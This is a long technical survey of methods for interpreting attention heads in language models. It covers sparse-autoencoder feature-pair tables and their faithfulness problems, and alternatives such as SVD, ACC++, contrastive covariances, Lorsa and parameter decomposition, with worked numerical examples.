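The four points lie in order along a straight line, and the second letter alternates between B and A, so no single cutoff on any direction can separate the sequences that end in A from those that end in B. A network can still identify the larger contribution, subtract it, and recover the second letter from what is left.

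An SAE could find the two letter directions and still give misleading activations. BA would appear as "B strongly, A weakly", when the weak activation actually means that A came second. If the SAE ignores weak activations, it loses the second letter, but the error is only about 1% of the squared length, as in the (10, 1) example.

An attention head could not decode this code directly. For a fixed query, the attention score is a linear function of the key vector, so it can't be high for both sequences ending in A and low for both ending in B. An MLP layer would first have to represent the second letter as a direction. A feature-pair table could then describe the head correctly, but an attribution graph that traced the new feature back to the weak activations would not show what their size means.

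The evidence for onion-like codes comes from small recurrent networks trained on artificial tasks, so it doesn't establish that language models use them. The nonlinear error of SAEs doesn't establish this either, because it has other possible causes. The curved representations that researchers have found in language models all lie in ordinary linear subspaces, so a matrix can extract them.

### Behaviour without a feature for it

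Smith's most general objection is that a system can know how to do something without representing it anywhere, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls tacit representation. A chess player might move a knight correctly by looking up an internal statement of the rule, but something still has to apply that statement. If applying a statement always required another one, the process would never end, so at some point the system must simply behave in the right way without looking anything up.

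Smith gives the example of AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. If it prefers one move because a search of 200 moves came out slightly better, there may be no single variable that represents the reason. A feature for "this is the better move" would represent the decision but not how the program reached it. Smith also mentions a variable that counts the repetitions of an internal procedure. Such a variable could have its own direction, but it would be hard to label from the texts that activate it, because its role only makes sense within the procedure.

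These are arguments about what is possible. AlphaZero's search is an explicit part of the program, and Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. One commenter on the essay doubts that current methods can distinguish a model that violates the strong linear hypothesis from one that satisfies it with features nobody can understand. Smith replies that a structure that has a clear function but doesn't fit the hypothesis would be evidence against it, and gives the circular representations as an example. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been better in the title than "could be wrong".

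This objection applies less to feature-pair tables than to a plain list of features, because the tables describe connections. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku retrieves a banana's colour before checking it. The weights of the concordance heads, which link "yellow" to "banana", may store part of that knowledge. A table for those heads can show the link even if no feature stands for "bananas are yellow", because the link is a single step between two features in one head. If a model reached a decision through many small adjustments across several layers, each table would show only a fragment of the process, and no row would correspond to the decision.

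## Can a sparse description match the outputs and misstate the mechanism?

A sparse replacement can reproduce a layer's outputs on almost all of its training data and still compute them differently. Training rewards a transcoder for accurate outputs and few active features, but not for following the layer's own steps. Feature-pair tables carry a related risk because, although they use the head's real weights, a different dictionary would divide the same attention score into different pairs.

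### A transcoder that memorises

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, constructs a case in which the true mechanism is known. The original network returns the absolute value of each number in a list. For each number, it adds the outputs of two neurons, ReLU($x$) and ReLU($-x$). Most numbers in the training data are zero, and the rest lie between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the same two functions for each number.

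Olah then made one input much more common than the others. In 5% of the data, the input was $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The transcoder now learned an additional feature that detects $p$ and outputs $p$:

$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b).$$

The original network handles each number separately and has nothing that corresponds to $p$. The extra feature makes the transcoder sparser, because one feature is active on $p$ instead of three. The transcoder's features for the first three numbers also changed, so that they stay off when the input is $p$.

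Olah reports no measurements of how far the outputs differ on other inputs, but an example with illustrative weights shows where they can differ. The inputs are zero or positive, with $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. The feature for each of the first three numbers computes that number minus half the sum of the other two, with negative results set to zero.

| First three inputs | Original network | Transcoder |
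|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.95, 0.95 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

The two networks agree on $p$ and on inputs where at most one of the three numbers is non-zero, but disagree when exactly two are. If each number is non-zero 5% of the time, at least two are non-zero in less than 1% of ordinary inputs, so the average error stays low.

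The third row shows that the mechanisms differ even close to $p$. Lowering the first input lowers all three of the transcoder's outputs, but only one of the original's. A layer's Jacobian lists how much each output responds to a small change in each input, so it captures this difference. When Olah added a penalty for any mismatch between the two Jacobians, the memorising feature disappeared, although the features for the three numbers remained slightly distorted.

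Olah calls the note very preliminary and doesn't present matching the Jacobian as a complete solution. A transcoder could match it with features that have large weights but are barely active. A perfect match may also be undesirable if the model uses superposition. When a concept is spread over ten neurons, the Jacobian picks up traces of the other things those neurons represent, which a good description should leave out.

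Real models probably memorise some texts, and a feature for a whole memorised text would be faithful in those cases. We can't tell from the transcoder alone whether the model has memorised a given text.

An ordinary transcoder has to match the residual stream after each layer, which limits how far it can depart from the model. A cross-layer transcoder can depart further because its early features can write directly to later layers. In the toy model of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, the original network needs a neuron in its second layer to combine two intermediate results, but the transcoder produces the right answer with no active features in that layer. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it increases little when a feature that is already active writes to another layer. A researcher who relied on the transcoder would conclude that the second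 layer does nothing, but the original network no longer produces the right answer when that layer's neuron is removed.

### An exact sum in any basis

A QK attribution avoids this problem within the head because it uses the head's own query and key matrices, and its terms add up to the real score once we include the bias and error. However, the sum would be exact with any dictionary, because the error is defined as whatever the dictionary leaves out. The terms would still add up if we chose directions and activations at random, or used no features at all. Even without any error, two SAEs can divide the same score differently, as we saw with merged concepts.

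Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found the same ambiguity in GPT-2 Small. They studied name-completion prompts like the earlier one about Mary and John, where the answer is "Mary". One of their dictionaries describes each activation with features for the repeated name (John), the answer name (Mary) and the order in which the names first appear. Another uses two features, each combining a name with the order and behaving roughly like a name feature plus half of an order feature. The two dictionaries give nearly identical reconstructions.

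These dictionaries would produce different tables. Suppose that in the first dictionary, the order features on the query and key sides together contribute 4 to an attention score. The second dictionary splits the order information evenly between two features on each side. The same 4 would then appear as four contributions of 1, in rows labelled with names, and no row would show that the head compares the order.

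Testing reconstruction accuracy can still rule out some dictionaries. Makelov and colleagues tried a dictionary with features for the first, second and third name in the sentence, and the approximation was poor.

### Comparison with supervised dictionaries

Makelov and colleagues built their dictionaries from labelled prompts as a standard for judging SAEs. To get the feature for "the repeated name is John", they averaged the activations over all prompts with that property and subtracted the overall average. They used 20,000 prompts to compute the features and another 5,000 to check them.

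They then edited the activations by swapping one feature for another, for example to change the answer name. As a reference, they replaced the whole activation with one from a prompt that contained the other name. The two methods led to the same prediction more than 80% of the time. For the repeated name, this is only weak evidence that the edits worked, because the unedited model often agreed with the reference too.

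SAEs did worse. Editing up to six features in SAEs trained on the task's own prompts could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the answer name. SAEs trained on general web text often needed edits to 32 or more features, and the largest edits replaced almost the entire reconstruction.

Makelov and colleagues also trained SAEs on the task prompts with every feature direction fixed at a random value. These did much worse than the ordinary task-specific SAEs, but about as well as the general-purpose ones. That is worrying for feature-pair tables, which normally use general-purpose SAEs. However, the comparison somewhat favored the random-direction SAEs, because they were trained on the task. The researchers also didn't tune their SAEs exhaustively, and they studied one task in one small model.

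Their supervised features gave a clear table for a head that helps to copy the answer name. Most entries were close to zero, except those linking the repeated name, the order and the answer name each to itself. The answer name's entry was unexpectedly negative, so the head suppresses attention to both names and relies on the order to distinguish them.

An SAE might not reveal this. In the same head's queries, SAEs learned features for many answer names but few repeated names, even though removing either kind of information changed the model's preference for the right answer by a similar amount. The answer-name signal was slightly stronger, and when the researchers weakened it, the SAEs learned more features for the repeated names. Makelov and colleagues call this feature occlusion. A table made with such an SAE could leave out one of the head's main interactions.

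### Random networks and random directions

If an interpretability score measures what a model has learned, it should fall when we replace the model's weights with random numbers. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random values with the same mean and variance as the original. They trained SAEs on the trained and random models and sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model labelled the features, then used the labels to judge which tokens activated them.

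The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, while the gap was wider in small models. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a token, so that no token had a consistent representation. Scores then fell almost to chance.

One possible explanation is that text is already sparse, since any particular word is rare, and a random network preserves much of that structure. But features in the random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, whereas those in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract features are as well as how well labels predict them.

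A random model could give us a table of feature pairs with both features labeled accurately. The QK weights would be meaningless, but with 256 million entries per head, some of the largest weights would probably look sensible by chance.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the trained model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. Before that, they tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known concepts in 100 dimensions. When some concepts were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the concepts, almost all common ones. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%.

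For real activations, mainly from Gemma 2 2B, they compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines. The first fixed the feature directions at random values, the second fixed the encoder, and the third let each direction move only a limited distance from its random starting point. They report these overall scores:

| Test | Trained SAEs | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
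| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts from individual features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

None of the baselines is completely random. In the third, each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so up to 36% of its squared length can come from training. Such a direction can have a similarity of 0.6 with a real concept, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This baseline can therefore learn a good deal, but the scores still don't separate features that training could place freely from features it could only adjust, so high scores are weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own units.

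### Proving how much an explanation covers

A stricter way to evaluate an explanation is to measure how much of the model's performance it can be used to prove. Running the model on every example proves its average loss exactly but requires the most computation. A compact proof uses knowledge of the mechanism to bound the loss with less computation, so a better explanation should give a tighter bound for the same amount of computation.

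*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) applies this idea to crosscoders, which resemble SAEs but reconstruct several layers from one set of features. The proof proceeds layer by layer. If the reconstruction is off by at most $\varepsilon$ before a layer, and the layer can magnify differences by at most $K$, the error afterwards is at most

$$K\varepsilon + \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the error in predicting the layer's output from the features. These worst cases compound quickly. With $K = 3$, an initial error of 0.1 can grow to 8.1 over four layers even if $\tau$ is zero. The researchers get an informative bound for a single MLP layer, but their bounds for whole models are too loose to be useful.

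Part of $\tau$ comes from features acting together. To measure this in MLP layers, the researchers find the feature with the largest input to each neuron on each token and count the input from all other features as interaction. In TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small story-writing model, the largest feature supplied on average only 30% of the total input. Keeping only that feature at each neuron of the second layer preserved 10% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered. With a crosscoder trained to reduce interactions, it preserved 63%.

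The language model was the same in both cases, so how much its features appear to interact depends heavily on the dictionary. This difference did not show up in the accuracy of the feature labels. Even with a stronger penalty on interactions, 88% of active examples and 92% of inactive ones could be correctly identified from the labels, compared with 90% and 91% for the ordinary crosscoder.

The researchers have no such bound for attention yet, but they propose a way to split the score. They first compute the average activation $\mu$ at each position in a text, then train the crosscoder on the differences $\delta$ from that average. Leaving out constant biases in the query and key, the score becomes

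$$s_{ij} = \mu_i^\top W_{QK}\,\mu_j + \mu_i^\top W_{QK}\,\delta_j + \delta_i^\top W_{QK}\,\mu_j + \delta_i^\top W_{QK}\,\delta_j .$$

The first term describes attention that doesn't depend on the text's content, such as attending more to the last few tokens. The other three correspond to the bias and feature-pair terms of the SAE expansion, though the third is only roughly equal for all keys, so it may not cancel completely in the softmax.

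An SAE's bias is the same at every position, so unlike $\mu$ it can't capture a preference for nearby tokens. The researchers scaled the features by their typical activations to make the coefficients comparable, and found that in one example text, one feature pair had a much larger coefficient than any other pair active at the two positions. They hope a small set of pairs can approximate a head, but one example can't establish that. The split also depends on the chosen average, because subtracting a different baseline would move contributions between the four terms without changing their sum.

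### What steering can and cannot show

Successful steering shows that a direction can affect the model's behaviour, but not that the direction is one of the model's own units. Any direction that partly overlaps with an effective one will work if we add enough of it. Suppose a feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the direction the model uses. Adding 5 units of the feature moves the activation 1 unit along the model's direction and 4.9 units perpendicular to it. This could be one reason the partly random SAEs did as well as trained ones at editing behaviour.

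Strong steering or repeated moderate edits can also push activations to values that the model never produces. For example, if we subtract a feature with an activation of 3 in one layer, it may already be absent in the next, and subtracting 3 again would leave it at −3. Makelov and colleagues saw edits to heads in neighbouring layers interfere in this way, so they computed all their edits from an unmodified run and applied them together.

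An intervention is most informative where rival explanations predict different results. In the absolute-value example, setting all three numbers in $p$ to zero gives an output of zero in both networks, so it doesn't distinguish them. But setting only the third number to zero gives 1, 1, 0 in the original and 0.5, 0.5, 0 in the transcoder.

Success on one prompt doesn't establish a general rule either. If researchers drew four prompts at random and steering worked on all of them, the lower 95% confidence limit on the true success rate would be only 47%. Twenty successes out of twenty would raise that limit to 86%. The four main prompts in the Claude 3.5 Haiku experiments were chosen deliberately, so we can't infer a general success rate from them.

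### Tests for a feature-pair table

A researcher should first test whether a table predicts attention on text that wasn't used to make it. The researcher fixes the list of pairs and their labels in advance, uses the listed pairs to estimate the score of every key in the new text, applies the softmax and compares the result with the real attention pattern. To test the labels separately, the researcher could show them to someone who can't see the coefficients and ask which token will get the most attention. The new text should include cases where a simple label might fail, such as years after 1986 for the head that links the two tokens of a year.

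Next, the researcher should ablate both the listed and the unlisted pairs. Because the score is a sum, the researcher can subtract a pair's contribution without changing the residual stream. Removing the unlisted pairs should barely affect the attention pattern or the answer. Removing the listed pairs should do about as much damage as replacing all the pairs' contributions with their averages over many prompts.

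Makelov and colleagues use a score for whole reconstructions that we can adapt to measure this. Suppose the model normally prefers the right name by 3.3 logits, and this falls to 0.8 when we replace all the pairs with their averages. If replacing only the listed pairs leaves 1.3, the score is $1 - 0.5/2.5 = 0.8$, where 1 is ideal. The unlisted pairs need a separate test because many small contributions can add up. A thousand pairs that each add 0.005 together add 5, more than a leading pair that adds 3. Their effects can also cancel when the pairs are removed together, so a stricter test would search for the most damaging combination.

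The last test repeats the analysis with a dictionary of random directions, keeping the numbers of active features and rows the same. If 20 rows from the trained dictionary recover 80% of a head's attention pattern and 20 rows from the random one recover 75%, the learned features add only 5 percentage points. A variant keeps the trained dictionary but replaces $W_{QK}$ with a random matrix of similar size. If people judge as many of the resulting pairs sensible as in the real table, the apparent meaning comes from the labels rather than the head.

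## Do other ways of dividing attention avoid these limits?

Many problems with feature-pair tables come from the dictionary, because researchers train it to reconstruct activations without considering what any head reads from them. Other methods take their units from a head's weights, from a contrast between chosen examples, or from training on attention. The most ambitious method splits up the weights of the whole model, but it also produces a table of pairs.

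### Directions from a head's own weights

We can write any matrix as a sum of simple terms that each link one direction to another. In the singular value decomposition (SVD), the directions on each side are also perpendicular to one another. For a head's QK circuit, this gives

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad s_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i \cdot u_k)(x_j \cdot v_k).$$

Here $u_k$ is a query-side direction, $v_k$ is its key-side partner, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the link between them. Each query direction interacts with only one key direction, so the table becomes a list. For a head with 64 dimensions, the list has at most 64 rows, while the table for a dictionary of 16,000 features has about 256 million entries. The rows add up to the exact score, with no reconstruction error because there is no SAE.

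*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) used this to study how heads in GPT-2 Small communicate. For a given pair of tokens, the method finds the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less and discards it as noise. Suppose six terms contribute 5, 2, 1, 0.5, −0.7 and −1. The last four add up to −0.2, so they are discarded, and the first two approximate the true score of 6.8 as 7. Usually 20 or fewer terms remained, and often just two or three. Which terms remained depended on the prompt, so the weights alone don't show which directions matter.

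The remaining directions also help to trace the score back to earlier heads. Franco and Crovella measured how much of each earlier head's output lay along these directions, using 256 name-completion prompts like the one about Mary and John. This generally picked out a small set of heads, including some that previous work had linked to the task. They did not trace contributions from MLP layers.

The SVD is well suited to the head that compares a character count with a line width. In the simplified version on a circle, the 16 entries of the feature-pair table become two rows, because

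$$\cos(\alpha - \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta + \sin\alpha\sin\beta .$$

It does less well when a head reads concepts in superposition. In the Y of French text, dates and program code, with $W_{QK}$ again the identity matrix, the plane has only two perpendicular directions, say the horizontal and vertical axes. The two rows contribute 0.75 and 0.25 both when a French token attends to another French token and when a date attends to another date. Only the signs of the underlying projections differ, so a label for either row would have to cover unrelated concepts. The choice of axes is also arbitrary, because the two singular values are equal and any other perpendicular pair would work as well.

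### Tracing attention to its causes

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, develop this approach into a method called ACC++. The name refers to attention-causal communication, the information from earlier components that causes a head to attend to a token. The method needs one ordinary run of the model on one prompt:

1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens that it links.
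2. Split the residual stream at the query position into the token embedding and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLP layers.
3. Project each of these parts onto each singular direction of the head. Every combination of a part and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Estimate how much each candidate adds to the attention weight after the softmax. Remove the candidates in order, largest first, until the weight falls below a threshold.

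The same steps apply on the key side. Repeating them for the heads that sent the signals produces a graph of the whole circuit. For models with rotary embeddings, the researchers rotate the residual vectors first, so a single decomposition of the head works at every distance between tokens.

Step 4 removes one of the main weaknesses of a QK attribution, that it ignores competition between keys. ACC++ gives no credit to a signal that raises every key's score equally. An earlier version, ACC, used scores before the softmax and produced much larger graphs. On the name-completion task in Gemma 2 2B, the average ACC graph had 688 components and 7,086 connections, compared with 87 and 215 for ACC++.

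The list of signals can still be incomplete. Suppose three signals add 3, 2 and 2 to a token's score, and the only other key scores 4. The token gets 95% of the attention, and removing the largest signal cuts this to 50%. With a threshold of 60%, the method would stop there and list only that signal, although removing the other two instead would have cut the attention to 27%. Franco and colleagues set the threshold by a heuristic and leave a more principled rule to future work. They also don't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal.

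Without a dictionary, each signal needs its own label. A language model wrote labels from the texts where a signal was strongest, and a second step tested whether a judge model accepted the label more often on such texts than on random ones. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the three models. The test only separates meaningful labels from noise, so a label can pass without being accurate.

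One result agrees with earlier work that used feature pairs. In GPT-2 Small, the head that copies the answer name receives different signals depending on the order of the names. When the answer comes second, as in "John and Mary", the main signal marks the second item in a parallel pair. This signal resembles the feature for a name after "and" that Ge and colleagues found. Because the two methods divide the score quite differently, this agreement is better evidence than either result alone. The results agree less when the answer comes first. The signals are then more general cues about sentence structure, whereas Ge and colleagues found a feature for the text's likely main topic.

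### Directions for a chosen concept

A researcher who already has a concept in mind can look for the directions a head uses to match it. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing keys that match the query on the concept with keys that don't, while holding everything else fixed. The method multiplies each query vector by each key vector to form a matrix, averages the matrices within each group, and subtracts one average from the other.

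To see why this isolates the concept, suppose the query vector is $z a + w b$ and the key vector is $z' c + w' d$. The numbers $z$ and $z'$ are each +1 or −1 and encode the chosen concept, and $w$ and $w'$ encode something unrelated. The product of the two vectors contains the term $zz'\,ac^\top$, which is $+ac^\top$ when the concept matches and $-ac^\top$ when it doesn't. The other terms have the same average in both groups, so they cancel, and the difference is

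$$C^+ - C^- = 2\,a c^\top .$$

This gives the query direction $a$ and the key direction $c$ that the head uses for the concept. If a concept needs several dimensions, the matrix has several large singular values, one for each dimension the head uses. The method can therefore treat a circle or a curve as one unit, which an SAE can't.

Lee and colleagues checked this on small artificial heads with 8 or 16 dimensions, where they knew the two hidden variables that determined the right token. When the head had more dimensions than the two variables needed together, the method recovered the correct number of dimensions for each variable. They then swapped two tokens' key coordinates within the recovered subspaces, which moved all the attention from the original token to the other one. Swapping coordinates in random subspaces of the same size moved much less attention.

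When the variables needed more dimensions than the head had, the head compressed them into overlapping directions and the method no longer recovered the right numbers, so superposition inside a head is a problem here too. Even without superposition, the heads split each variable, which the researchers had treated as a single unit, into independent parts. Lee and colleagues point out that a concept defined by people may not be the unit the model uses.

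They also applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. In heads that pick out items of a requested kind from a list, they found subspaces for semantic categories. They found other subspaces for binding, which keeps track of what belongs with what in a text. They can attribute part of a score to these subspaces and report how much remains unexplained. But a researcher has to think of each concept first and build examples for it, so the method is better for testing a hypothesis than for discovering what an unfamiliar head does.

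### Units trained on attention

Other researchers train a new dictionary, called an attention-output SAE, that rewrites the combined outputs of all the heads in a layer as a sum of sparse features. Each feature's direction has a block of entries for each head, and the sizes of these blocks show which heads contribute. Because a head's output is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, we can also divide a feature's activation among those tokens. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* reports interpretable features in models with up to 2 billion parameters. This method can capture a job that several heads in a layer share, but it describes only what the heads moved and doesn't explain why they attended where they did.

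Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) replaces the whole attention layer with a much larger set of tiny heads, only a few of which are active on any token. Each head reads a single direction from earlier tokens and writes a single direction at the current one. The heads are trained to reproduce the original layer's output, and researchers have applied the method to models as large as Llama 3.1 8B. Like a multi-token transcoder, Lorsa can find functions that are spread across several of the model's heads. But Lorsa learns new query and key weights, whereas a multi-token transcoder combines the model's own attention patterns. A Lorsa head could therefore produce the right output while computing where to attend differently from the model. Franco and colleagues make a similar criticism of replacement models in general, which learn from activations without using the model's own weights.

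Luger and colleagues object that attention-output SAEs and Lorsa both split copying across many units. Fully describing a 64-dimensional head that copies any content would take at least 64 units, because each unit writes along only one direction. The units' labels might be "copies a surname" or "copies a French verb". Each label could be correct, but nothing in the dictionary would show that the units all follow the same rule, so we would have to notice their shared attention pattern and group them ourselves.

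QK diagonalisation deals with the other half of the head. It learns query features $f_k$ and key features $g_k$ in matched pairs, so that

$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_k f_k(x_i)\, g_k(x_j).$$

Each query feature interacts only with the key feature it is paired with, as in the SVD. Unlike in the SVD, the directions don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the head has dimensions. For the answer-selection head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one matched pair could replace a block of similar entries.

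The approximation reintroduces an error term. The matching can also force features to merge or duplicate. If a query feature should attend strongly to adjectives and weakly to verbs, the dictionary needs either one key feature that responds to both or two copies of the query feature. Each head also gets its own pairs, so a job shared by several heads is still split across separate sets of pairs.

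### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the model's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq and colleagues, led by researchers at the company Goodfire, applied it to a language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six attention heads per layer. Their version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum $\sum_c u_c v_c^\top$ plus a small remainder. Each term is a subcomponent that reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. The directions needn't be perpendicular, and there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has dimensions.
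2. Train a second network to estimate the causal importance of each subcomponent at each token. An importance of 0 means that we can remove the subcomponent there without changing the model's output, and 1 means that we can't.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by a number between its importance and 1. Important subcomponents stay fully on, while unimportant ones can be on, off or anything in between.
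4. Run the model with these altered weights and penalise any difference from the original output. Some of the numbers in step 3 are random, and an optimiser chooses others to do as much damage as possible. Further penalties keep the number of important subcomponents low and discourage any one from being important too often.

The damaging choices in step 4, the adversarial ablations, matter because a decomposition can give the right output even when its parts are misleading. Suppose a single weight of 1 does the same thing for all French text. We could replace it with separate subcomponents for recipes, poetry and law, each with a weight of 1, and a fourth with a weight of −2 so that the total is still 1. On a recipe, we mark only the recipe subcomponent as important, and running it alone gives the right output. But if the other three really are unimportant, we should also be able to keep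 the poetry and law subcomponents and drop the fourth without changing the output. Doing so raises the weight to 3 and gives the wrong output, whereas a single subcomponent with a weight of 1 passes every such test.

This requirement works against feature splitting, and the results bear that out. The researchers repeated the decomposition with half, two times and four times the original number of available subcomponents. In all cases, between 6,500 and 7,000 were live, meaning that they were active at least once in a million tokens. In transcoders trained on the same model, the number of live features grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. (The main run had 9,972 live subcomponents by a different criterion. On average, 205 of them had some importance at a given token.)

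A second comparison measured how often larger decompositions split the same units more finely. In a transcoder with 4,000 features, 57% of the features had more than one close match in a transcoder with 32,000. The same was true of 2.7% of subcomponents when the smallest VPD run was compared with the largest. This is good evidence that VPD avoids the splitting that gives one fact several rows in a feature-pair table.

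The description loses some of the model's performance. When only the subcomponents with any importance remain, the model's loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training.

### Six subcomponents or 150?

Bushnaq and colleagues use the prompt "The princess lost her crown" to show what adversarial ablation adds. After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that predicts "her" and found a circuit of six. Four carry information about femaleness from "princess", and two respond to the verb. With only these six, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

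When an optimiser chose which of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents to keep, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A search that included such adversarial ablations kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability of "her" under attack was then 0.443. The six can produce the right word, but they leave out parts of the model that suppress other words. Like unfaithful transcoders, they match the output without fully describing the mechanism, and ordinary ablation would not have revealed this. The larger set is much harder to interpret, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't try to explain all of it.

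The full decomposition fails under stronger attacks. The table shows how far the altered model's predictions move from the original's as the optimiser takes more steps to find damaging ablations:

| Optimisation steps | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. At 160 steps, removing only subcomponents marked as unimportant therefore makes the predictions far worse than uniform guessing.

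Bushnaq and colleagues want better robustness but argue that requiring perfect robustness would be too strict. Suppose 1,000 inactive subcomponents each add a little interference, half +0.01 and half −0.01, so the total is zero. An optimiser that removes all the negative ones leaves a total of 5, even though no ordinary use of the decomposition would remove exactly that set. To limit this, they make the optimiser choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of texts. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, so it is hard to judge how serious the failure at 160 steps is.

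### Pairs of subcomponents

In attention, the query and key matrices each become a sum of subcomponents, so the score becomes a sum over pairs. If subcomponent $c$ of the query matrix reads $v_c$ and writes $u_c$, and subcomponent $c'$ of the key matrix does the same with $v_{c'}$ and $u_{c'}$, then, leaving out the remainders,

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{c,c'} (x_i \cdot v_c)\,\big(u_c^\top R_{i-j}\, u_{c'}\big)\,(v_{c'} \cdot x_j).$$

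The matrix $R_{i-j}$ is the rotary embedding's rotation for the distance between the tokens. Each pair's coefficient therefore varies with distance, whereas the Gemma tables have a single number for each pair. The vectors $u_c$ and $u_{c'}$ have a separate block of entries for each head, so the same pair can act in several heads at once.

The table is also far smaller. In the model's second attention layer, the query matrix has 15 live subcomponents and the key matrix has 48, which makes 720 pairs. With a separate coefficient for each of the six heads, the whole layer has 4,320 numbers at each distance.

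The clearest example is attention to the previous token. One head in this layer puts about 60% of its attention on that token on average, so researchers would normally call it the previous-token head and study it alone. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent account for this behaviour in several heads. Both are important on nearly every token (96.7% and 99.8%). Their coefficient is large and positive at short distances and weak or negative further back.

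When the researchers ablated the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. Ablating any other query subcomponent had no visible effect on average attention. Removing only this pair's contribution to the scores also destroyed the attention to recent tokens. This tests a pair more directly than the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which steered whole features. These heads seem to read mostly different information from the previous token, but the evidence is weak.

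Bushnaq and colleagues don't call this attention superposition, because several heads can share one job even when the layer has no more jobs than heads.

The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words such as "the". Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at distances that vary by head. So one head can take part in both behaviours, which the table lists as separate pairs.

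### Which objections return?

Large coefficients still don't guarantee attention, because keys compete in each head's softmax. Subcomponents can also be active without mattering. One query subcomponent responds to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but it is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" came earlier. In those cases, the query-key pair seems to detect phrases such as "it is". In some texts, however, the verb attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, which a label based on typical examples would miss.

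Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents are polysemantic, doing one job when the input points along the direction they read and an unrelated job when it points the opposite way. This could put the wrong sign in a table computed without a prompt. The researchers decide whether a pair attracts or repels attention by using the sign of each subcomponent's average activation on the tokens where it matters. Suppose a subcomponent's activation is +2 on 70% of those tokens and −2 on the other 30%. The average is +0.8, so the table gives the correct sign for the first job and the wrong one for the second. Scores computed for a particular prompt avoid this problem because they use the actual activation.

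Different random seeds also give different subcomponents. When the researchers matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart from another seed, the average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the directions the subcomponents read and 0.48 for the directions they wrote. Ordinary transcoders reached 0.81. Transcoders trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, did slightly worse than VPD, so the training objective may explain much of the difference. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, another seed could give a different but equally good table, and a single row would be weak evidence about the model's own units.

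Copying is still split into pieces, because each subcomponent reads from only one direction and writes to only one. A later step in the method groups subcomponents into larger components, which could in principle rejoin the pieces. But it groups only subcomponents that are important at the same token, and the query and key sides of an induction head usually act at different tokens. The researchers rarely used this step.

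Parameter decomposition has made the most progress on feature splitting, position and jobs that cross heads, but only in a small model. The other methods have worked in larger ones and leave more of those problems in place:

| Method | Main improvement | Main remaining limit | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular vectors | No dictionary or reconstruction error | Unrelated concepts can share a direction | GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) |
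| ACC++ | Accounts for competition between keys | Many signals have no clear meaning | Up to Gemma 2 2B |
| Contrastive covariances | Finds concepts with several dimensions | Researchers must choose the concept first | Toy heads, Qwen 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Attention-output SAEs | Combine heads within a layer | Don't explain where heads attend; split copying | Up to 2 billion parameters |
| Lorsa | Finds jobs that cross heads | Learns its own attention; splits copying | Up to Llama 3.1 8B |
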